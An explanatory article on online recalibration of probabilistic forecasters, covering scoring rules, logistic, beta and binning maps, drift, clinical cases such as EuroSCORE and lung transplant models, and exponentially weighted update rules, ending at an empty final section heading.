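# Online and streaming calibration of forecasters: exponential forgetting, drift and the cost of adapting

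## What a calibration updater does

A calibration updater is a procedure that corrects a forecaster's probabilities and revises the correction each time an outcome arrives. The forecaster, called the base forecaster, may be a weather service, a statistical model that estimates a patient's risk of dying in surgery, a machine-learning classifier or a person. The updater needs only the probabilities that the base forecaster issues and the outcomes that follow.

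A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, events that it puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, write the condition as P(Y = 1 | S = r) = r for every r between 0 and 1, where S is the stated risk and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

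### Scoring a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster has issued 100 forecasts and has used only three numbers: 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events | Observed frequency | Sum of squared errors | of which miscalibration | of which refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 8.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 7.5 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 5.0 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
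| All | 100 | 39 | 39% | 21.0 | 1.3 | 19.7 |

This forecaster is overconfident. The unlikely events happened twice as often as stated, and the near-certain ones happened much less often than stated. The Brier score measures the error in the forecasts as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. After a forecast of 90%, the squared error is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The squared errors here add up to 21.0 over 100 forecasts, which gives a score of 0.210.

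The score is exactly the sum of miscalibration and refinement. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) traces this result to work published between 1963 and 1983. Miscalibration is the squared distance between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency, weighted by group size, which here is (50 × 0.1² + 30 × 0² + 20 × 0.2²) / 100 = 0.013. Refinement is the score the forecaster would have earned by stating each group's observed frequency instead, which here is (50 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.7 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.197. Refinement measures how well the groups separate events from non-events.

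A correction that only relabels the groups therefore cannot lower the score below the refinement term. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) explains that recalibration after the fact can reduce only miscalibration, so any further improvement has to come from more informative forecasts. Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. Someone who said 39% every time would have been perfectly calibrated on these 100 events but would have scored 0.238, worse than the overconfident forecaster.

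Some of the 0.013 is due to chance. The observed frequency in twenty outcomes seldom matches the forecast probability exactly, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster who issued the same 100 forecasts would still show a miscalibration of about 0.004 on average.

Log loss is the other common score. It equals −log p when the event happens and −log(1 − p) when it does not, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the event does not happen, raising the forecast from 90% to 99% increases the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 and the log loss from 2.3 to 4.6. A forecast of 100% makes the log loss infinite. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) sets out the same split for log loss, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of distance between probability distributions) in place of the squared distance. For the overconfident forecaster the split is 0.633 =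 0.053 + 0.580. Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by stating the true probability, so an updater can aim at either without an incentive to distort its forecasts.

### The recalibration map

A recalibration map is a function that turns a raw probability into a corrected one. The most common version works on the logit, or log-odds, of a probability p, which is log(p/(1 − p)). The logit is 0 at 50%, −2.20 at 10% and +2.20 at 90%, and it has no upper or lower limit. On that scale the logistic recalibration map is a straight line:

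logit(corrected p) = intercept + slope × logit(raw p)

An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 leave every forecast unchanged. Mishra and colleagues credit the method to the statistician David Cox, in 1958. Machine-learning researchers know the same map as Platt scaling, after a paper of 1999. The two parameters do quite different things:

| Raw forecast | Intercept −0.5, slope 1 | Intercept 0, slope 0.7 |
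|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3% | 17.7% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 84.5% | 82.3% |

The intercept multiplies the odds of every forecast by the same factor, here about 0.61, which corrects forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. Forecasts near 50% move the most in percentage points. A slope below 1 leaves a 50% forecast unchanged and pulls all others toward 50%, which corrects overconfidence. A slope above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50% and corrects underconfidence.

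The map that minimises log loss on the 100 forecasts has an intercept of −0.16 and a slope of 0.53. It turns 10%, 50% and 90% into 21%, 46% and 73%. The Brier score falls from 0.210 to 0.198, so nearly all the miscalibration is gone.

With a positive slope, the map never changes the order of the cases, so it cannot make a forecaster better at telling risky cases from safe ones. It also has only two parameters, an intercept and a slope, so it cannot fully calibrate a forecaster whose errors change direction several times between 0 and 100%.

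### The loop

An updater runs the map inside a loop:

1. The base forecaster issues a probability for the next case.
2. The map, with its current intercept and slope, turns that probability into a corrected one, and the user acts on it.
3. The outcome arrives.
4. The updater adjusts the intercept and slope, and the new values apply from the next case onward.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) describe essentially this loop for hospital models in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*. The order of the steps matters because no forecast may use its own outcome. Gupta and Ramdas (2023) make this rule part of their definition in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, where the parameters for case t depend only on the forecasts and outcomes up to case t − 1. The fall from 0.210 to 0.198 in the example breaks the rule because the map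 was fitted to the same outcomes used to score it, which makes the map look better than it is. The loop records every corrected probability before its outcome arrives, so the running score is a fair test.

The usual alternative is to fit an intercept and slope once, on held-out data (cases not used to build the base model), and keep them. This works well and is simpler to run and explain if conditions stay stable, but the correction becomes outdated if they change, and it may be outdated from the start. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a disease that becomes steadily more common over a five-year window of data. A model fitted to that window is calibrated to its middle, so it is about two and a half years out of date when released.

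Gupta and Ramdas simulated a more drastic version. The share of cases with the event fell from 95% to 5% over 6,000 steps, and they trained the base model on the first 1,000. The gap between that model's predictions and the truth kept widening, while the online map kept up. But continuous updating has drawbacks. Jenkins and colleagues note that a patient whose condition has not changed may get a different risk next month because the model has changed, and that an audit comparing hospitals may need a model that stays fixed.

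### Which drift the map can repair

Drift is a change over time in how the base forecaster's probabilities relate to the outcomes. It can come from changes in the base rate, the mix of cases, or the relation between cases and outcomes, and the calibration map corrects for some of these better than others.

A pure change in the base rate, called label shift, is the easy case. Events become rarer or more common, but the cases with the event look as they did before, and so do the cases without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds for any case equal a likelihood ratio times the overall odds of the event, and only the overall odds have changed. If the base rate falls from 10% to 5%, the odds of every forecast should be multiplied by 0.47, so a forecast of 30% should become 17%. This lowers every logit by 0.75, which an updater can do by changing its intercept. The adjustment does not affect discrimination,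 the ability to rank cases by risk, as *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) notes. It also does not correct earlier errors, because an error in the log-odds before the shift is the same size after it, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows.

A change in the mix of cases may not require recalibration. If the base forecaster is right about each kind of case, it stays right when one kind becomes more common. If it was right only on average, it can become miscalibrated. For example, a model that gives 20% to two kinds of patient whose true risks are 10% and 30% is calibrated when the two kinds are equally common. When the riskier kind makes up three quarters of the total, the true average is 25%. Adjusting an intercept can correct the average forecast, but the model will still give both kinds of patient the same forecast.

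In another, more extreme simulation by Gupta and Ramdas, the relation between a single input and the outcome never changed, but the input drifted out of the range on which they had trained the base model. Midway through the stream, the model's predictions matched the outcomes poorly, and the online map helped only slightly, mainly by making the forecasts less confident. Near the end, the model predicted the opposite of what happened, so the map reversed its predictions with a negative slope, and accuracy was high again.

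A change in the relation between predictors and outcome is the hardest to generalise about, because the correction needed depends on the form of the change. If better care lowers the odds of death by the same factor for everyone, updating the intercept is enough. If all the predictors weaken in proportion, updating the slope corrects for it. But if the effect of one risk factor changes and the others stay the same, two patients with the same raw forecast can need different corrections, which no function of the raw forecast alone can supply. In heart surgery, for example, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) found in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* that left ventricular function and surgery on the thoracic aorta had come to carry less risk than a static model assigned to them.

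All three changes often occur together. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* simulated this combination and measured the calibration slope that remained after recalibration. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the forecasts are still too extreme. Correcting only the intercept left the slope at about 0.75. Correcting the slope as well brought the typical value to between 0.95 and 1.00, but the extra parameter added noise. In one version the results ranged from 0.74 to 1.29, compared with 0.66 to 0.83 when only the intercept was corrected.

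### EuroSCORE, a model that aged

EuroSCORE estimates the risk that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Its first version appeared in 1999, and its record in Britain is one of the best-documented cases of calibration decaying over time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) summarises data on 317,292 operations between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the model's average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%.

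Predicted risk rose because patients had become older and fewer of them came for a simple bypass operation, yet deaths fell. Meanwhile, anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved, which may have made surgeons more willing to take on such patients. The model still ranked patients about as well as before. Its c-statistic, the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

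By a rough calculation from the averages, an updater would have needed an intercept of about −0.33 at the beginning and about −1.05 at the end to match the average forecast to observed mortality. The calculation treats every patient as average, which understates both intercepts somewhat. A one-off correction based on the first year would have left the average forecast in the last year at about 5.6%, twice the observed mortality.

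Official updates to EuroSCORE came slowly. A recalibration exercise in 2010 led to EuroSCORE II, and in 2022 the EuroSCORE team was asking hospitals for data for a third version. In *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023) followed EuroSCORE II through 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. It predicted too many deaths throughout. The intercept needed to correct it ranged from −0.81 to −0.02 by quarter, while the slope stayed around 1 (0.85 to 1.21). They found no substantial trend in performance, so the error looks more like a steady bias than the drift of the first model, and even a single local correction would have removed a good part of it.

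### Lag and noise

An updater for EuroSCORE would have had to weight each new batch of outcomes against the older ones. Lag error comes from relying on outcomes older than the latest change. If an updater gives every operation since 2001 the same weight, its correction still partly reflects how surgery was done in 2001. Noise error comes from relying on too few outcomes. The Dutch registry recorded about 103 deaths a quarter, so few that chance alone moves the estimated intercept by about 0.1 in a typical quarter. An updater that used only the latest quarter would pass that noise on to every patient's forecast.

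Feng and colleagues describe the same tension as one between updating too eagerly, which can leave the corrected model worse than the original, and updating too slowly, which leaves it worse than the best sequence of corrections in hindsight. Larger and more frequent updates usually make the second problem less likely and the first more likely.

*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated both changing and constant event rates. When the event rate rose or fell steadily, the calibration intercept of the model without updates moved further from zero at each prediction time. When the event rate was constant, the updated models had intercepts and slopes further from their ideal values, so it was better not to update. The weight an updater gives to the newest outcome is in effect a guess about whether the event rate is changing, since this isn't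 known in advance.

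## Choosing how much of the forecaster to update

An updater that forgets old outcomes relies on a limited number of recent ones, which limits how much of the forecaster it can usefully re-estimate. It can adjust as little as the intercept or as much as every coefficient of the base forecaster. Updating more parameters lets it correct more kinds of miscalibration, but also makes the forecasts more sensitive to chance variation in the recent outcomes.

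### How much one outcome is worth

The logistic map turns x, the logit of the raw forecast, into a corrected probability q. For an outcome y, which is 1 or 0, the derivative of the log loss is q − y with respect to the intercept and (q − y)x with respect to the slope. The second derivatives are q(1 − q) and q(1 − q)x², respectively. They measure how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, which is the information that one outcome carries about each parameter. Their sum over all outcomes is the Fisher information, and the standard error of each estimate (its typical chance error) is one over the square root of that sum. If the base forecaster is nearly calibrated, the raw probability p can replace q in these formulas.

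With 100 outcomes, half forecast at 30% and half at 70%, each outcome contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to the information about the intercept. The total is 21, so the standard error is 1/√21, or about 0.22. An error of that size turns a 50% forecast into 55%. The logits are ±0.85, and their square is 0.72, so the information about the slope is 21 × 0.72 = 15.1 and the standard error is about 0.26. The table gives the number of outcomes needed for the same precision with other forecasts, again with half on each side of 50%.

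| Forecasts | Information per outcome, intercept | Information per outcome, slope | Outcomes needed, intercept | Outcomes needed, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 0.248 | 0.010 | 85 | 1,510 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.210 | 0.151 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.090 | 0.435 | 233 | 35 |
| 2% and 98% | 0.020 | 0.297 | 1,070 | 51 |

Forecasts near 50% carry almost no information about the slope, because multiplying a logit near zero by the slope hardly changes it. After 100 outcomes at 45% and 55%, the standard error of the slope is 1.0, too large to distinguish a forecaster who needs no correction from one whose forecasts are worthless. Confident forecasts are far more informative. However, the smallest numbers in the table are optimistic, because only three or four of 35 forecasts at 10% and 90% would turn out wrong, and the formula is unreliable with so few errors.

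For rare events, the information about the intercept is close to the number of events, which is why medical guidance on sample size counts events instead of patients. At a 2% event rate, the 1,070 outcomes include about 21 events.

Rare events also make the intercept and slope hard to estimate separately. When all the forecasts lie on the same side of 50%, shifting the logits has much the same effect as stretching them. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, give a variance for the slope that corrects for this overlap. With the correction, the information depends on how widely the logits spread around their own average, not on their distance from zero. Suppose half the forecasts are 1% and half are 4%. Under the uncorrected formula, about 50 outcomes would bring the standard error of the slope down to 0.26, but the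 corrected formula requires about 1,900. Estimating the slope as well also makes the standard error of the intercept about six times as large. Measuring logits from a typical forecast, here about 3%, removes most of that increase, which matters for any updater that adjusts the two parameters separately.

All these figures assume independent outcomes. A hundred forecasts about the same storm carry much less information than a hundred about different storms.

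### The price of a parameter

Estimating a parameter from n outcomes adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss of each new forecast. An estimation error adds about half its square times the information per outcome, and the expected squared error is 1/(n × information per outcome), so the information cancels. With 100 outcomes, each estimated parameter adds about 0.005, whatever the event rate.

Estimating a parameter adds error from noise in the data, while leaving it at its default adds error if the default is wrong. On average, the two errors are equal when the true value lies one standard error from the default. With 100 outcomes forecast at 30% and 70%, estimating the slope improves on the default of 1 on average only if the true slope is below about 0.74 or above 1.26. Shrinkage is a compromise that moves the parameter only part of the way from its default to the estimate.

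A parameter also looks better on the data used to fit it than on new data, by another 1/(2n). So an extra parameter is worth adding if it lowers the total log loss on the fitted outcomes by more than 1. This rule is Akaike's information criterion, a standard way to compare models. For the overconfident forecaster with 100 forecasts at 10%, 50% and 90%, fitting the intercept and slope together lowered the total log loss from 63.3 to about 58.2. That reduction of about 5.1 is well above the 2 needed to justify two parameters.

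### Intercept and slope

Updating only the intercept is often enough, as it was for EuroSCORE II in the Netherlands, where the slope was already about right. The intercept also needs the least data to estimate. Pavlou and colleagues calculate that it takes 50 to 100 events to bring its standard error below 0.15.

*Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) gives an example of overconfidence that a slope corrects exactly. Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats its inputs as independent, receives k copies of one well-calibrated input. It counts the same evidence k times, which multiplies the logit by k, so a slope of 1/k restores the original probability. Real forecasters make milder versions of this mistake whenever they combine overlapping evidence.

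Pavlou and colleagues find that estimating the slope with a standard error below 0.15 takes between 40 and 280 events. The number varies widely because models that separate cases well issue more extreme forecasts, which carry more information. A common rule of thumb is 100 events and 100 non-events. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) call such rules a problematic starting point, since precision also depends on the distribution of the forecasts. *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports that even 200 events and 200 non-events can give imprecise estimates of calibration.

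The logistic map should take the logit of the forecast as its input, as online Platt scaling does. Some software applies a logistic curve directly to the raw probability instead. Kull and colleagues point out that no choice of parameters then leaves the forecasts unchanged, so the map can make a calibrated forecaster worse. With logits, an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 leave the forecasts unchanged.

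### The beta map

The beta map of Kull and colleagues gives low and high forecasts their own slopes:

logit(corrected p) = c + a × log(p) − b × log(1 − p)

Near 0, log(1 − p) almost vanishes, so a acts as the slope for low forecasts. Near 100%, the slope is b. The beta map can therefore correct a forecaster who is overconfident about unlikely events but sound about likely ones. If a and b are equal, it reduces to the ordinary map with an intercept and a slope, and if both are 1 and c is 0, it leaves every forecast unchanged. The point where the slope changes cannot be adjusted. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) shows that, on the logit scale, the beta map is roughly two straight pieces that meet at 50%, and gives an example where the true map bent elsewhere and the beta map did not capture the bend.

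The third parameter needs many more outcomes than the slope does. With 100 forecasts split equally among 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the standard error is 0.21 for the common slope and 1.3 for the difference between a and b. Reducing that second standard error to 0.26 takes about 2,450 outcomes. If every forecast is 30% or 70%, the third parameter can't be estimated from any number of outcomes, because two forecast values can determine only two parameters.

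For the overconfident forecaster, a beta map with a = 0.77, b = 0.24 and c = 0.37 turns forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% into exactly the observed 20%, 50% and 70%. This perfect fit lowers the total log loss by only about 0.16 compared with the two-parameter map, far less than the 1 needed to justify a third parameter. Kull and colleagues found that the beta map beat logistic calibration for a wide range of classifiers, but they compared it with the logistic curve on raw probabilities and fitted each map once to a fixed data set. The case for the beta map is weaker for a streaming updater, because forgetting keeps the sample small.

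### Separate bins

Histogram binning does not assume a smooth curve. The user sorts past forecasts, divides them into bins of equal size and replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin. This can correct errors that change direction several times between 0 and 100%, but it makes all forecasts in a bin identical and so discards any ranking within the bin. The corrected values also need not rise from one bin to the next. Isotonic regression, a related method, merges neighbouring bins until they do, but Kull and colleagues note that it overfits small data sets.

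Each outcome informs only its own bin. With 100 outcomes spread evenly over ten bins, the estimate for a bin whose true frequency is 30% has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 84 outcomes per bin, or 840 in all. By the price rule, fitting ten bins to 100 outcomes adds about 0.05 to the log loss, roughly as much as the overconfident forecaster's miscalibration does. Smooth calibration curves, which are almost as flexible as bins, have the same problem. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, in which the model was perfectly calibrated. Where the model gave a risk of 90%, the estimated curves ranged from about 60% to 100%.

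In return, the guarantees for bins assume nothing about the shape of the miscalibration. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) shows that the number of outcomes needed grows in proportion to the number of bins, with a small logarithmic factor, and to the inverse square of the error allowed. An earlier guarantee, for a version that uses separate data to set the boundaries and to estimate the frequencies, needs about 17,500 outcomes to bring ten bins within 10 percentage points with 90% probability. Gupta and Ramdas call that figure conservative. On a credit-default data set with 1,000 outcomes, about 79% of forecasts were within 5 points of the observed frequency when the same data served both purposes, compared with 63% when they split the data. The guarantees assume that all outcomes come from one unchanging distribution,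 so drift undermines them. Bins also adapt slowly to drift. If the base rate falls, every outcome helps correct a single intercept, but each outcome helps correct only one of ten bins.

### Refitting the whole model

A refit re-estimates every coefficient of the base forecaster, so it can follow a change in the effect of a single risk factor. It needs the original inputs for every case and has far more parameters to estimate than recalibration does.

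Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, describe a closed testing procedure for choosing among the options. It first tests whether a refit fits the new data significantly better than the original model, and keeps the original if not. Otherwise, it tests the refit against a new intercept, then against a new intercept and slope, and stops at the simplest correction that the refit does not significantly beat.

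Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested these choices on a stream of real outcomes. Their model predicted death within a year of a lung transplant in the United States. They fitted it to 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died, and followed 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, of whom 13.2% died. They divided the later patients into 24 quarters, each with about 456 patients and 60 deaths. After each quarter, they updated the model and tested it on the next, starting each update from the previously updated model. The table compares updates that used only the newest quarter with updates that used the newest eight.

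| Strategy | Parameters per update | Brier score, 1 quarter | c-statistic, 1 quarter | Slope, 1 quarter | Brier score, 8 quarters | c-statistic, 8 quarters | Slope, 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.113 | 0.608 | 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.113 | 0.607 | 0.92 |
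| Closed testing | 0 to 15 | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.600 | 0.64 |
| Refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

Refitting on one quarter did no better than leaving the model alone. Estimating fifteen coefficients from 60 deaths made the forecasts so erratic that the calibration slope fell to 0.02, meaning that differences between the forecasts were almost unrelated to differences in risk. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a large rise in creatinine, a marker of kidney function, so the data could not determine that coefficient. With eight quarters of data, the refit caught up with recalibration on the Brier score but never beat it.

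Closed testing also performed poorly with one quarter of data. It selected no update 12 times out of 24 and a full refit five times, so it often missed real drift and sometimes responded to it with the most fragile option.

Updating the intercept alone did at least as well on the Brier score as updating both parameters. The information formulas suggest this is because one quarter of data was enough to estimate the intercept but not the slope. The fall in mortality amounts to a shift of about −0.35 on the logit scale, and the standard error of the intercept after one quarter is about 0.14. The slope needed to move from 1 to about 0.8, but its standard error was roughly 0.3 because this model's forecasts were so close together. With eight quarters the slope's standard error falls to about 0.1, and estimating the slope did bring the calibration slope up to 0.92.

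Recalibration did not benefit from less frequent updates. When Schnellinger and colleagues updated the intercept and slope every eight quarters instead of every quarter, the Brier score rose from 0.113 to 0.114 and the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, which measures the gap between predicted and observed deaths across risk groups, rose from 18.5 to 59.2.

The study covers one disease and one rather weak model. It also used each quarter's one-year outcomes to forecast the next quarter, which no hospital could do because those outcomes would not yet be known. This probably makes every updating strategy look better than it would in practice, so the comparison among those strategies is more reliable than the comparison with never updating.

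### A correction head for time-series models

The same choice arises for neural networks, where a full refit can mean changing millions of weights. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) proposes a method called OMPB, which freezes the base forecaster and updates only a small layer on its output, the correction head. If the forecaster predicts the next H values of a series, the head computes a linear correction to those H numbers and multiplies it by a gate between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 leaves the original forecast almost unchanged. The head is similar to the recalibration map, but it works on numeric forecasts and has H × H weights instead of one slope and H shifts instead of one intercept.

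Huang and colleagues compared updating only the head with two versions that also updated part of the base forecaster, either its last layer or small low-rank matrices added to its weights (LoRA). They tested these on three streams whose conditions differed from the training data. A model trained on one electricity-transformer station forecast another station 96 hours ahead, a model trained on influenza-like illness up to 2020 forecast the COVID-19 period 48 weeks ahead, and a model trained on Miami's weather forecast New York's 96 hours ahead. The table gives the mean absolute error, where lower is better.

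| Stream | No updating | Head only | Head and last layer | Head and LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 2.56 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Influenza-like illness | 1.30 | 0.93 | 1.48 | 1.66 |
| New York weather | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Updating the head alone did best on all three streams, and on the influenza stream both of the more flexible versions did worse than no updating. The number of parameters doesn't fully explain this. At 96 steps the head has 9,312 parameters, more than the 2,816 that LoRA added on the transformer stream, and on the weather stream just 780 extra weights in the last layer raised the error from 0.43 to 0.74. Which weights are updated seems to matter as well. OMPB penalises large changes to the head but not changes to the weights inside the base forecaster.

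The outcomes in this test arrived after one step, although a forecast 96 hours ahead can't be fully checked until 96 hours have passed. When Huang and colleagues delayed the outcomes by the whole forecast horizon, updating the head gave a higher mean absolute error than no updating on two of the three streams. A small head reduces the risk of fitting noise but doesn't solve the problem of out-of-date outcomes.

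### When refitting wins

Recalibrating with a fixed increasing function cannot improve the ranking of cases, so a base forecaster that has come to rank them badly needs a refit. The c-statistic changed slightly for the recalibrated lung-transplant models because pooling quarters that had different corrections reorders patients across quarters. Van Calster and colleagues note that recalibration can change the ranking when there are three or more possible outcomes, but it also needs more parameters. For three outcomes it needs six, compared with eight for a full refit of the small pregnancy model they studied.

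That model is a case where a refit is justified. Its developers had fitted it to only 197 women, 12 of whom had an ectopic pregnancy, and Van Calster and colleagues updated it with data on 1,422 women from the same hospital and 873 from another. Recalibration improved it greatly, but closed testing still led to re-estimating the coefficients. The new data set was several times larger than the old one, so there was little reason to keep the original coefficients. Penalising the changes to the coefficients still improved calibration, and Van Calster and colleagues advise full revision only when the sample for every outcome is large.

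How much to update depends on the size of the change as well as the size of the sample. In *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models*, Martin, Mamas and colleagues (2017) simulated a new population for which five older models already existed. They compared a refit by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, with stacked regression, which recalibrates the five old models and combines them with one weight each. With only 200 new cases and the same predictor effects in every population, stacking had a c-statistic of 0.712 and the refit 0.681. When the effects differed strongly between populations, stacking had 0.728 and the refit 0.760, but a hybrid that recalibrated the old models and also adjusted individual coefficients under a penalty did best, at 0.769.

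The recalibration map can be updated more often than the forecaster. Its intercept can change after each outcome, as can its slope if the forecasts are spread widely enough, while an occasional refit of the forecaster on a much longer record restores the ranking. After each refit, the map's intercept and slope have to be reset to 0 and 1, or to values estimated on the new model's forecasts, because the old values corrected the previous model's errors.

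## The exponentially weighted update, step by step

After each outcome, the usual rule moves the intercept a small, fixed share of the way toward the value suggested by that outcome. This share is the update weight, w. Each update multiplies the influence of all earlier outcomes by the forgetting factor, λ = 1 − w, so an outcome's influence declines exponentially with its age.

### A running bias

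The simplest correction is a single number, the average amount by which outcomes have recently differed from the forecasts. If e is the newest error, meaning the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast, the update is

new bias = (1 − w) × old bias + w × e

Suppose w is 0.02 and the bias stands at +0.010, so events have lately happened one percentage point more often than forecast. Then an event forecast at 70% does not happen, so the error is −0.7. The new bias is 0.98 × 0.010 − 0.02 × 0.7 = −0.004. The updater adds this to the next forecast, so a raw 70% becomes 69.6%.

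The updater stores one number, the current bias, and can discard each error after using it. Past errors still count because the bias includes them. The newest error has weight w, the one before it w(1 − w), the one before that w(1 − w)², and so on. With w = 0.02, an error from 50 outcomes ago has 36% of the weight of the newest.

This recursion is the oldest form of exponential smoothing, a family of business forecasting methods. Snyder (1988), in *Statistical Foundations of Exponential Smoothing*, traces the family to Holt in 1957, Brown in 1959 and Winters in 1960, who presented the methods as rules of thumb. The methods appealed to firms buying their first computers because a recursion needs little calculation and little stored data. Snyder also gives a model under which the rule is optimal in large samples. In that model, the true level of the series moves after each forecast error by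 a fixed fraction, w, of that error. Setting w to 0.02 therefore assumes that 2% of every forecast error reflects lasting change and the rest is chance.

UCAR's *Bias Correction in Ensembles* describes how the US weather service corrects its ensemble forecasts with the same recursion, called a decaying average. The recursion suits temperatures better than probabilities, because a corrected probability can fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. For example, adding a bias of −5 percentage points to a forecast of 3% gives −2%. Corrected probabilities therefore need to be limited to that range, or the correction needs to be made on the logit scale.

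### Discounted counts

An updater that works with probability bins keeps two numbers for each bin, a discounted count of forecasts, n, and a discounted count of hits, k. When a forecast falls in the bin and its outcome y arrives, the updates are

n ← λn + 1

k ← λk + y

and the corrected probability for the bin is k/n. Suppose the 70% bin holds n = 20 and k = 14, and λ is 0.98. A failure changes n to 20.6 and k to 13.72, so the corrected probability falls from 70% to 66.6%.

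The discount must apply to both the hit count k and the forecast count n. *CRPS Learning* (2021), a paper on combining forecasts online, stresses that forgetting should apply to every quantity an algorithm updates recursively. If only the hits were discounted, n would grow without limit while k levelled off, and the estimated frequency would fall toward zero.

After many outcomes, n settles at 1/w, which is 50 here. From then on, k/n follows the running-average recursion exactly, with the outcome in place of the error. While n is still small, each outcome changes k/n more, as the failure in the example did.

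The designer also has to decide whether a forecast in one bin should discount the counts in the others. If it does, and forecasts are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin holds a total weight of only about 5 when w is 0.02. If each bin discounts only its own counts, it holds a weight of 50, but the outcomes behind that weight come from about the last 500 forecasts in the stream.

### A gradient step for the intercept and slope

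With logistic recalibration, no simple count gives the best intercept and slope, so the updater moves them in the direction that would have lowered the log loss on the newest outcome. With x again for the logit of the raw forecast, q for the corrected probability and s for the step size, the updates are

intercept ← intercept + s × (y − q)

slope ← slope + s × (y − q) × x

With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, the map leaves a 70% forecast, whose logit is 0.847, at 70%. If the event fails to happen, y − q is −0.7. With a step of 0.05, the intercept moves to −0.05 × 0.7 = −0.035 and the slope to 1 − 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.847 = 0.970. The next raw 70% forecast has a corrected logit of −0.035 + 0.970 × 0.847 = 0.787, which is 68.7%. The same update changes a raw 10% to 10.3%, a raw 50% to 49.1% and a raw 90% to 89.1%.

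If the event had happened, y − q would have been 0.3, and the next raw forecast of 70% would have become 70.5%. When a calibrated forecaster keeps saying 70%, there are on average seven small upward adjustments for every three larger downward ones, and they cancel out.

A constant step gradually discounts old outcomes, even though the formulas contain no forgetting factor. Suppose the intercept is too high by a small amount d. The corrected forecasts are then too high by about q(1 − q)d, so the average update lowers the intercept by s × q(1 − q) × d. Each outcome therefore closes, on average, a share s × q(1 − q) of the gap, as in a running average with that update weight. For forecasts of 70% and a step of 0.05, the share is 0.05 × 0.21 = 0.0105, which gives a memory of 1/0.0105, or about 95 outcomes.

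The slope has its own memory, 1/(s × q(1 − q)x²). The table gives both memories for a step of 0.05, with half the forecasts on each side of 50% so that the two parameters do not affect each other.

| Forecasts | Memory of the intercept (outcomes) | Memory of the slope (outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 81 | 2,010 |
| 30% and 70% | 95 | 133 |
| 10% and 90% | 222 | 46 |
| 2% and 98% | 1,020 | 67 |

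A step size is therefore an awkward way to set the updater's memory. If the base forecaster's predictions become bolder, the intercept adapts more slowly and the slope faster, even though the updater's settings haven't changed.

A very confident forecast that fails can also move the map too far. With the step of 0.05, one failed 99.9% forecast cuts the slope from 1 to 0.655, and the next raw 90% becomes 80%. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, limit this effect by dividing each gradient by a running average of the recent gradients' size. Their method recalibrates whole distributions, for exchange rates and inflation, but updates its map in much the same way, starting from a map that changes nothing. It also splits each parameter into a slow part, which keeps every adjustment until later ones reverse it, and a fast part, which decays toward zero.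 With a decay factor of 0.85, one of their settings, a fast adjustment halves in about four steps. A temporary disturbance can therefore move the forecasts without permanently changing the map.

### A second-order step

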